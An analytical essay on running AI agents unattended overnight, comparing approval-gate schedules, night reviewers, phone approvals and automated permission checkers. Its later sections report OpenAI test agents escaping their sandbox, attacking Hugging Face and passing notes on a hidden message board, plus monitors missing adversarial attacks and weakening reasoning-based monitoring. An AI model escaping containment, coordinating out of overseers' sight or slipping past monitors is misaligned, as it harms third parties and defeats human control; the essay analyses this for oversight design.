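Some agents at Monks, the agency business of the advertising group S4 Capital, work for 36 to 48 hours, mostly on the agency's own software, according to Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. Staff write the requirements, and several agents divide the work, test it against the requirements and review each other's code. Wesley ter Haar, who runs AI at Monks, says that agents worked that long while "not making mistakes".

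Monks gives no count of runs or faults. If agents made one serious mistake every eight hours on average, a rate made up for illustration, only about one 48-hour run in 400 would have no serious mistakes. His agents may be much more reliable than that, or they may catch and repair their mistakes as they go. Agents that test against a written requirement will pass code that meets it even if the requirement is wrong.

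Ter Haar says that two-week cycles now take two days, with agents working nonstop. Two days of nonstop work equal six eight-hour office days, so longer hours explain a large part of the drop from ten working days. The rest must come from something else, such as faster work.

### Marketing that reacts to events

Monks is now adapting this arrangement to social media and performance marketing, which is advertising judged by clicks and sales. The agents respond to events such as a new trend, a run of comments or a post that is doing badly. One client is due to move its social media work to the system early next year. Canva sells a similar product, which Fortune (2026) reports can search for breaking technology news overnight, identify trends, then write and schedule posts. Neither company has published results from unattended nights.

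A social media trend that peaks at 22:00 may be over by 9:00, so an agent that posts at once can catch a trend that even ten agents may miss the next morning. But engagement data become available only after publication, and deleting an offensive post doesn't remove the screenshots. If a person approves the agent's draft at 9:00, the company avoids the embarrassment but may miss the trend. The gain therefore depends on whether the company lets the agent publish unattended.

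### Work that gains little

#### Unclear aims

Humphreys says the hardest part of engineering at Canva is still defining the problem and turning vague or conflicting requests into exact specifications. Poughia also cites a January Anthropic report, which found that engineers could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks.

Suppose a manager asks for a better welcome page for new customers and leaves at 17:00. An agent can produce a page within the hour and test whether the buttons work. It can't test whether the page is better, because it doesn't know whether the manager wants more people to finish signing up, fewer calls to the help desk or a more modern look. Any polishing over the next fifteen hours would be based on a guess, so ten minutes of conversation at 16:30 would help the manager more than a whole night of the agent's work.

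Creative work has a related difficulty, because people recognise a good idea only when they see it. Ter Haar says that agents can produce 50 usable, on-brand ideas in ten minutes, but that when marketers ask for bolder ones, perhaps five of the 50 are any good. At that rate, a 16-hour night would yield 4,800 bold ideas, of which 480 might be good. Reviewing them all at one minute each would take two working weeks. Monks' marketers could get a batch of 50 in ten minutes during the working day, so they have no reason to run the agent overnight.

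#### Choices that wait for a decision

Some projects have a clear aim but are stalled until one person makes a decision. Suppose the head of product will choose between two layouts for a payment page at 10:00 on Thursday. An agent could build both on Wednesday night, and the team would throw one away. If a page takes an hour to build, this saves one hour, because an agent that waited for the decision could finish the chosen page by 11:00.

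Building every version quickly becomes wasteful as the number of open choices grows. Covering k yes-or-no choices takes 2ᵏ versions, so three choices require eight versions, seven of which are discarded. Building every version makes sense for one or two choices if each version takes many hours to build, or if seeing the versions would help the person decide.

Making decisions before the agents start usually helps more. Sumner decided in advance to translate Bun all at once and copy its structure closely, which let the agents work through the nights. Rushing can also make decisions worse. Ter Haar says that staff are tempted to let the agent "just go do it" without working through the problem, and Monks is discussing whether to slow them down on purpose.

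#### Negotiation and sales

Working overnight saves little time in a negotiation because the other side keeps office hours. Suppose a supplier and a customer in the same city exchange six rounds of offers. The customer's answers arrive at 17:00, and its lawyers start reading replies at 9:00. The supplier's agent could reply at 17:10, while a salesperson would reply at 9:30 the next morning. The agent would let the lawyers start half an hour earlier in each round, saving three hours over the whole negotiation.

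The supplier could lose much more than that if a customer accepts a price that the agent offered by mistake, because it may have to honour that price. The agent also can't test whether it gave away too much, because the supplier rarely learns what the customer would have paid. If a customer signs a contract with a 10% discount, for example, the supplier may never know whether a smaller discount would have been enough.

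Selling across time zones is more promising, since a customer nine hours away may answer while the supplier's staff sleep. Preparation, such as reading a customer's published accounts before a morning meeting, is also more promising, but it seldom takes a whole night. If both companies had agents with authority to sign, the agents could complete a deal overnight, though each company would first have to decide what its agent may concede.

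#### Experiments that outlast the agent's work

Larger training experiments can run for hours or days, and the agent has almost nothing to do while they run. *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which agents ran four research projects for more than 30 days. Training took 90 to 99% of a typical cycle. In a day with eight hours of training, the agent spent 20 to 40 minutes planning, writing code and reading results. The system's software monitored the training without calling the language model.

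The extra hours help here only because the agent can start the next experiment when the last one ends. The gain depends on how long each experiment takes. In the table, studying a result and starting the next experiment takes half an hour, and one machine does all the training.

| Length of each run | Runs a week if a person starts them, 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays | Runs a week if an agent starts them at any hour |
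| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 hours | 15 | 56 |
| 24 hours | 5 | 6.9 |
| 6 days | 1 | 1.2 |

When runs take a day or longer, the machine is already busy every weeknight, so the agent mainly fills part of the weekend. If the experiments don't depend on one another, a researcher can fill that time without an agent by queuing several runs on Friday afternoon. If more machines are available, an agent can also keep several experiments going at once, as *Athanor* (2026) does, so that one slow run doesn't hold up the others.

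An agent can run out of ideas before it runs out of hours. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent had ten weeks to improve the design of an image-recognition model, one experiment at a time. It submitted about 150 jobs, and those that ran properly took a median of 2.5 hours. A person starting three such runs every working day would have submitted the same number. The comparison is loose because a few runs lasted for days, but the agent clearly did not complete 56 runs a week.

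The agent's first successful change produced about 80% of the total improvement on the first set of images. Later in that phase it ran 29 experiments and kept six, with an average gain of 0.17 percentage points. Progress resumed after people gave it access to research papers and let it change the code more freely. In the last phase the agent wrote several times that it should try a different kind of design, then tried another small variation. Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of this on their own rule, which kept a change only if it immediately improved the score. An unattended agent that gets stuck this way on a Friday evening could keep trying similar changes until Monday.

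This was one run on one problem, but Zhang reports a similar slowdown. His best project improved by 52% over more than 200 experiments, and most of the gain came in the first 50. People redirected the agents once every three to five days, usually to make a major change of approach. A project that needs people so rarely would lose little if its agents had to wait for office hours to be redirected.

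### The kinds of work compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the cases above. "High" means agents working overnight produce sound work that the team could not easily get by running more agents in the daytime. "Middling" means the work is sound, but daytime agents could do most of it, few people need it by morning, or the team must accept a serious risk to get it. Many jobs are rated "low" mainly because the agent can't do them properly alone. These jobs are urgent and each step has to wait for the one before, so they would gain a great deal from the extra hours if the agent could use them well.

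| Work | A machine can check it | Needs no closed office | Mistakes can be undone | Steps depend on each other | Someone can use it sooner | Gain from the extra hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Porting a program that has thorough tests | Yes | Yes, once people settle the plan | Yes, before release | Yes | Yes | High: saves weeks |
| Long coding run with exact requirements | Mostly | Yes | Yes, before release | Mostly | Often | High, if the requirements are right |
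| Short training experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on one machine | Sometimes | High with one machine, middling with many |
| Machine-checked proofs | Yes, except the statement | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Middling: reliable but seldom urgent |
| Tests and routine maintenance | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | No | Slightly | Middling: daytime agents could do most of it |
| Overnight feature coding | Partly | If the instructions are complete | Yes, before release | Partly | If someone reviews it that day | Middling: many jobs fit into the day |
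| Event-driven marketing | Only after publication | If the agent may publish | No | No, but events don't wait | Yes | Middling: fast, with a risk of public mistakes |
| Experiments lasting a day or more | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Often | Sometimes | Low: the machine already runs overnight |
| Bold creative ideas | No | No | Yes | No | Rarely | Low: choosing takes longer than producing |
| Tasks with unclear aims | No | No | Partly | Often | Often | Low: the agent builds on a guess |
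| Choices that wait for a decision | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Often | Low: the decision sets the date |
| Negotiation and sales | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Often | Low: the other side is asleep |

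## Can gates be arranged so that fewer hours are lost?

A team can keep its gates even for the jobs that gain most from running overnight, such as translating a program that has thorough tests. Dropping the gates would give the team 8.4 times the running hours if the agent now needs approval every half hour, but only 1.3 times if it needs approval every 64 hours. To judge what unattended running is worth, a team should compare it with the best gates it could use, which may be much better than its present ones.

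A team can approve longer jobs before it goes home, hire reviewers for the night, answer requests by phone, or let software decide the routine ones. The running hours below use the same assumptions as the figure of 8.4, including half an hour for each approval.

### Plans in the evening, releases in the morning

The easiest change is to time approvals so that the longest jobs run overnight. Suppose a reviewer starts reviewing a seven-hour job at 9:00 and a 16-hour job at 16:30 each weekday, and each review takes half an hour. The agent works from 9:30 to 16:30 and from 17:00 to 9:00 the next morning. It stops on Saturday morning, when Friday's job ends, so it runs for 115 hours a week. Her ten approvals take five hours a week. An agent with a gate every four hours also needs ten approvals a week, but runs for only 40 hours.

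If she approves a 64-hour job on Friday evening, the total rises to 163 of the week's 168 hours. The agent works all night on a separate copy of the code and can't change anything outside it. A release gate holds its results until somebody has read them.

*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes an arrangement close to this one. Dan Holloran, a software developer, has his Mac mini start Claude Code five times a day, at 1:05, 6:05, 11:05, 16:05 and 21:05, to work on eight of his projects. If it runs every day of the week, 25 of the 35 weekly runs start outside office hours. He files feature requests the night before. A lead agent repairs broken code first, then deals with his review comments and requests, and gives each job to a helper agent with a fresh copy of the code.

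The agents have their own GitHub account, which can open pull requests but can't approve or merge them. Before a helper opens a pull request, a separate copy of the model reviews the changes, without seeing the helper's reasoning, until it finds nothing more to fix. Holloran is asked to review only after every automated test passes.

When a job needs a decision from Holloran, the lead agent writes the question in a file, with a reference number, instead of guessing. It can then move on to other jobs in its queue, so a question at 1:00 need not stop work for the rest of the night. A team with one long job, in which each step depends on the one before, would gain less because the agent would have nothing else to do.

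In one November run the agents opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. If that took him three hours, he spent about five minutes on each of the 36. He may have gone that fast because the earlier checks were good, or because he read lightly. He gives no total for the five months and no count of faults, and some of the eight projects are small websites. His account is good evidence that one person can keep such a system going for months, but weaker evidence about the quality of the work.

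He also admits that he misjudged how far the agents could trust strangers' comments on his pull requests, and that access tokens, which work like passwords, leaked into the agents' session records. Keeping an agent away from the main code is therefore not enough if it can read outside messages and has credentials for other services. Some logins failed without warning, which can waste a night before anyone notices. When he made the projects private, the agents used up a month's allowance of automated testing in 11 days.

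The owner also has to anticipate which permissions the agent will need. Holloran uses Claude Code's non-interactive mode, which is for runs with nobody at the keyboard. According to Anthropic, in recent versions such a run by default refuses any action that needs approval unless the owner has allowed it beforehand. If an engineer forgets one permission at 17:00, part of the work may be missing at 9:00.

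Half an hour may also be too little time to plan 16 hours of work. Jarred Sumner spent three hours on the translation rules before his agents rewrote Bun. In the podcast episode *Gamemaking and AI coding with Jamon Holmgren* (Holmgren and Heinze, 2026), the programmer Jamon Holmgren describes his "Night Shift" routine, in which his agents run overnight and he spends the day thinking the system through. But even three hours of planning every working day would total 15 hours a week, less than the 20 that a reviewer spends on an agent with a gate every half hour.

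The main risk is that the agent spends the whole night on a bad plan, but this risk is worse without gates. If the agent makes a serious mistake every eight hours on average, as in the earlier calculations, and a reviewer spots it at the next gate, about 58 hours of the 115-hour week are useful. A single job that ran all week without gates or tests would produce eight useful hours.

### Reviewers around the clock

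A team can keep gates closely spaced if someone is always available to approve. Staffing one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before leave and sickness. Andy's Support Notes, a newsletter about customer support, allows 280 hours a year for these, which raises the figure to 4.8. Soon's *How many people does one 24/7 post need?*, from a company that sells scheduling software, puts it at 4.47 in the United States and 5.18 in Britain. The American figure is low because it includes only legally required annual leave, and the United States requires none. Rounded up to whole people, these estimates come to five or six per seat.

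With a gate every four hours, having reviewers on duty around the clock raises an agent's working week from 40 hours to 149. But the night and weekend reviewers would be on duty for 128 hours to add those 109 agent-hours. If they cost $75 an hour, an invented figure that includes a premium for night work, each added agent-hour would cost $88 in reviewers' pay, probably more than the agent itself costs per hour.

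The cost per agent-hour falls quickly as each reviewer covers more agents. An agent that stops for review after every four hours of work needs a reviewer for half an hour in every four and a half, so one reviewer can serve nine agents. The same 128 reviewer-hours then add 1,024 agent-hours, at about $9 each. Night staff therefore make sense for a company that runs many agents and has enough daytime staff to check the output.

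Keeping people on call is cheaper than keeping them at a desk, since they can sleep until the phone rings. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, the company keeps two engineers on call at a time and lets nobody spend more than a quarter of their time on call, so a single office needs at least eight engineers. If two offices share the duty, Google wants at least six in each. It prefers two offices partly because night shifts harm people's health.

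An on-call rota suits gates that an agent rarely reaches at night. An agent that starts at 17:00 and reaches a gate after every four hours of work would call the person on duty at 21:00, 1:30 and 6:00, which nobody would tolerate for long.

Offices in several time zones could take turns handling approvals instead, although Andy's Support Notes calls full follow-the-sun cover "far easier said than done". Approvers have less to hand over than developers do, but the approver in the second office was not there when the first office discussed the plan. If she is unsure, she can hold the request until the first office reopens, which loses the hours, or approve something she does not understand.

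### Approval by phone

Some people cover all the shifts themselves, and the tools make this easy. In July, GitHub (2026) extended live phone alerts to Copilot sessions started outside its mobile app, so users can see when an agent needs an answer.

Suppose one person approves gates from 7:00 to 23:00 every day of the week, and the agent reaches a gate after every four hours of work. The agent works from 7:30, with half-hour stops for approval, until it reaches a gate at 1:00, where it waits until morning. It works 112 hours a week on this schedule, nearly three times the 40 hours it works when gates are approved only in office hours. Getting up at 1:00 to approve one more gate would add 28 hours a week. Approving gates on evenings and weekends therefore adds more than twice as many hours as getting up at night.

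Founders of small companies go further. Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal interviewed several for an article that Mint republished. Aditya Sharma, whose company Keel makes troubleshooting software, said the cost of having his agents blocked for eight hours is "way too high". He had recently gone to bed at 6:00 after a night with them. Peter Pezaris, who founded Proxon, typically works from 7:30 until 2:00. Tejas Bhakta, who runs two companies on agents, feels "angst" when they are not running (Small, 2026, *Young Founders Are Using AI Agents to Run Their Entire Lives*).

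None of them says how much money a blocked night loses or how long it delays products. Pezaris told Bindley that he loses a week's worth of work for every minute he is away. He also estimates that his company runs 30 times faster with agents, which would make a minute worth half an hour. Sharma complains partly that his agents may finish at any point in the night. A finished agent needs another job, so a longer list at bedtime would recover many of those hours.

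Ajay Kalia, another founder, controls his agents from his watch, which buzzes every ten minutes with a new request. Over his working day, from about 6:00 to 22:00, that would be 96 requests. He told Bindley he doubted it was healthy to give an agent permission in the middle of a run.

People also make decisions and solve problems less well when they have just woken up. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* reports that the impairment is greatest immediately after waking and can be more severe when people wake between about 3:00 and 5:00. In some studies people recovered within minutes, while in others the effects could last up to two hours.

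*Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which junior officers woken early in the morning for a simulated crisis made markedly worse decisions than a group tested by day. Its own experiment found that waking people at night did not increase anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number they hear. But being woken does impair reasoning and the ability to pick out information, and an approver needs both to decide at 3 a.m. whether an agent may delete a customer's records.

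### Software for the routine, people for the rest

Most of the actions an agent asks permission for are harmless. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a checker that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built before Claude Code had its auto mode. The checker used a small model to approve the routine 90% of his agent's actions and sent the rest to a person through Slack.

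If software gives nine out of ten approvals, the time between human approvals grows tenfold. The table starts from an agent that needs approval every half hour. It assumes that the software's checks take no time, the remaining requests are evenly spaced, and people answer only in office hours.

| Share of approvals that software gives | Time between human approvals | Human approvals a week | Agent hours a week |
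| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 hours | 40 | 20 |
| 90% | 5 hours | 10 | 50 |
| 97% | 16.7 hours | 5 | 83 |
| 99% | 50 hours | 3 | 150 |
| All | No stops | 0 | 168 |

Raising the share from 90% to 99% triples the agent's hours. Going from 99% to all of them adds 12%.

Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the earlier default. An agent that used to stop every half hour would then work 45 hours a week instead of 20. Zhou uses auto mode overnight. He once started an agent at 22:00 that worked until 5:00 and left him three pull requests to review in the morning. His team gives its night agents tasks that have a measured score, so that they can tell whether a change helped.

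The engineers in Vorwerck's account still make some decisions themselves. Chad Kunsman, at the software company Gusto, checks each action by hand when an agent works on live systems. Evan Magnussen, at the healthcare company Garner Health, does not let the software approve messages to other people. Both keep control over actions that a team can't easily undo. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the feature, so they show how satisfied customers use it but give little evidence of how often it fails.

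Software checks sometimes miss things. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, wrote attacks to get past Claude Code's auto mode. The checker missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These attacks were far more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

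A monitor may also stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. OpenAI monitors agents that run on GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised actions, and warns that this may pause legitimate work, including long-running tasks (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action. A task sent through the API stops altogether. A false alarm at 23:00 could therefore stop work for ten hours.

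Monitoring can be expensive too, though it is usually cheaper than night staff. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its internal monitoring costs about 20% as much as the computing it monitors. A reviewer at $75 an hour costs $1,200 for a 16-hour night, so at those rates monitoring software is cheaper for any team whose agents use less than $6,000 of computing a night.

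Part of that monitoring is reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that this method is becoming less reliable as models improve (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Some models can now finish complex tasks without writing down any reasoning.

### How little the last step adds

The table compares the arrangements. People's time includes approvals but not reading the finished work, which takes about as long however the agent ran, unless the team stops reading it.

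| Arrangement | Agent hours a week | People's time | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval every half hour, in office hours | 20 | 20 hours a week | The agent is idle for most of the week |
| Approvals at 9:00 and 16:30, with 16-hour jobs overnight | 115 | 5 hours a week | A bad plan runs until morning |
| The same, with a 64-hour job on Fridays | 163 | 5 hours a week | A bad plan runs all weekend |
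| Reviewers around the clock, gate every four hours | 149 | 4.2 people before leave | Cost, and night staff who know less about the job |
| One person by phone, 7:00 to 23:00 daily, gate every four hours | 112 | 14 hours a week, in 28 interruptions | Tired approvers |
| Software gives 99% of half-hourly approvals | 150 | 1.5 hours a week | Harmful actions that the software misses |
| No gates | 168 | None | Nobody can stop a mistake |

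A team that replaces half-hourly approvals with two well-timed ones a day gains 95 agent-hours a week. Removing the gates completely then adds 53 more, 48 of them at the weekend. If the team already fills its weekends with long jobs, removing the gates adds five hours, or 3%.

These totals assume that the team has enough work to fill every night. Many teams do not, and a team with shorter jobs would lose more hours at its gates. But that loss comes from having too little work ready, and removing the gates would not give the team more work.

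A well-timed gate still delays releases, which matters when a fault is affecting customers. A team can handle such cases by letting software release a narrow class of changes that it can reverse automatically.

### What an unwatched weekend can cost

The clearest public example of unwatched agents doing harm began on Saturday 11 July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted until Monday, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents a week later, on 20 July.

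The delay after the attack ended included five ordinary working days, so the weekend doesn't fully explain it, though a person on duty on Saturday might have limited the damage. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on Thursday 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether it had been affected, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI began to piece the events together on Sunday 19 July, so the decisive work happened at a weekend.

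OpenAI's staff were at work all that week but did not know where to look. At a conference in August, they said that the agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board that employees did not know about (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI told reporters that it had closely monitored only its highest-risk work. Weekend staff with the same records would probably have missed the same signs.

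OpenAI's new rules rely on faster detection around the clock. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up worrying activity, and it pages its safety, security and research teams for the most serious alerts. If those teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The agents can therefore run unattended, but somebody has to be on call.

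#### The price of the pause

On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on, and the computing used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, fell sharply. It paused this training for two weeks for its newest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, more than five weeks after the discovery, and some smaller runs were still waiting on 1 September. Forlini reports that outside experts estimate the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays" but gives no total.

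Some of the delay came from tighter rules for Astra, which OpenAI imposed after finding early evidence on 7 August that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Astra had no part in the attack. In the following week, the processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, according to OpenAI, but researchers used about 85% of the freed capacity for other models. With the 17.2% rise in the other models' share, these figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%. Restrictions of this kind delay particular projects but leave few machines idle.

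Most companies' agents pose a far smaller risk. OpenAI was testing these models' hacking skills with the usual safeguards removed, and it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Still, the pause allows a rough comparison between a halt and the hours lost to gates. An agent that stops for two weeks loses 336 running hours. One such halt would cancel more than six weeks of gains if removing the gates had gained 53 hours a week, and about 67 weeks of gains if it had gained only five.

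That comparison favours gates only if they prevent halts. OpenAI's case doesn't show that they do, because approvers who did not know about the message board might have approved everything the agents asked for.

### Do tired approvers protect anything?

Defenders of unattended agents reply that human approval is often a formality. Anthropic's August figures support this for step gates, where an agent requests permission for a single action. Claude Code users approve 97% of those requests. Most of them are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless.

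Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. At one request every ten minutes, Kalia would reach his fiftieth in the early afternoon.

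Adding a human check to auto mode would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943, because the testers stopped six that auto mode let through. Neither the testers nor auto mode caught the other 110, about one in ten.

Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the comparison. The testers worked in a practice environment where a wrong approval could harm nobody, and they might have read more carefully with their own employer's data at stake. The results from real sessions point the same way, though. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

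Frequent gates also encourage people to avoid them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of the people who use it from the command line have written rules that let some commands run without approval. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because tired engineers had begun to bypass the checks altogether. Requiring approval every half hour may therefore protect a company less than it expects.

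People take plans more seriously than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. Many of those rejected plans must have been turned down over taste or misunderstanding rather than danger, but the rejections show that the reviewer has read the plan and has an opinion about it. Agents therefore lose most of their week to step gates, the gates that people attend to least, and a team that replaces them with an evening plan gains hours without losing much protection. Anthropic's experiment did not test release gates, and at the software company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment.

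A gate can stop an agent at 2:00 on a Sunday without an alert reviewer, because the action waits until somebody answers. The danger comes at 9:00 on Monday, when a reviewer may find dozens of requests from the weekend and want to clear them before her first meeting.
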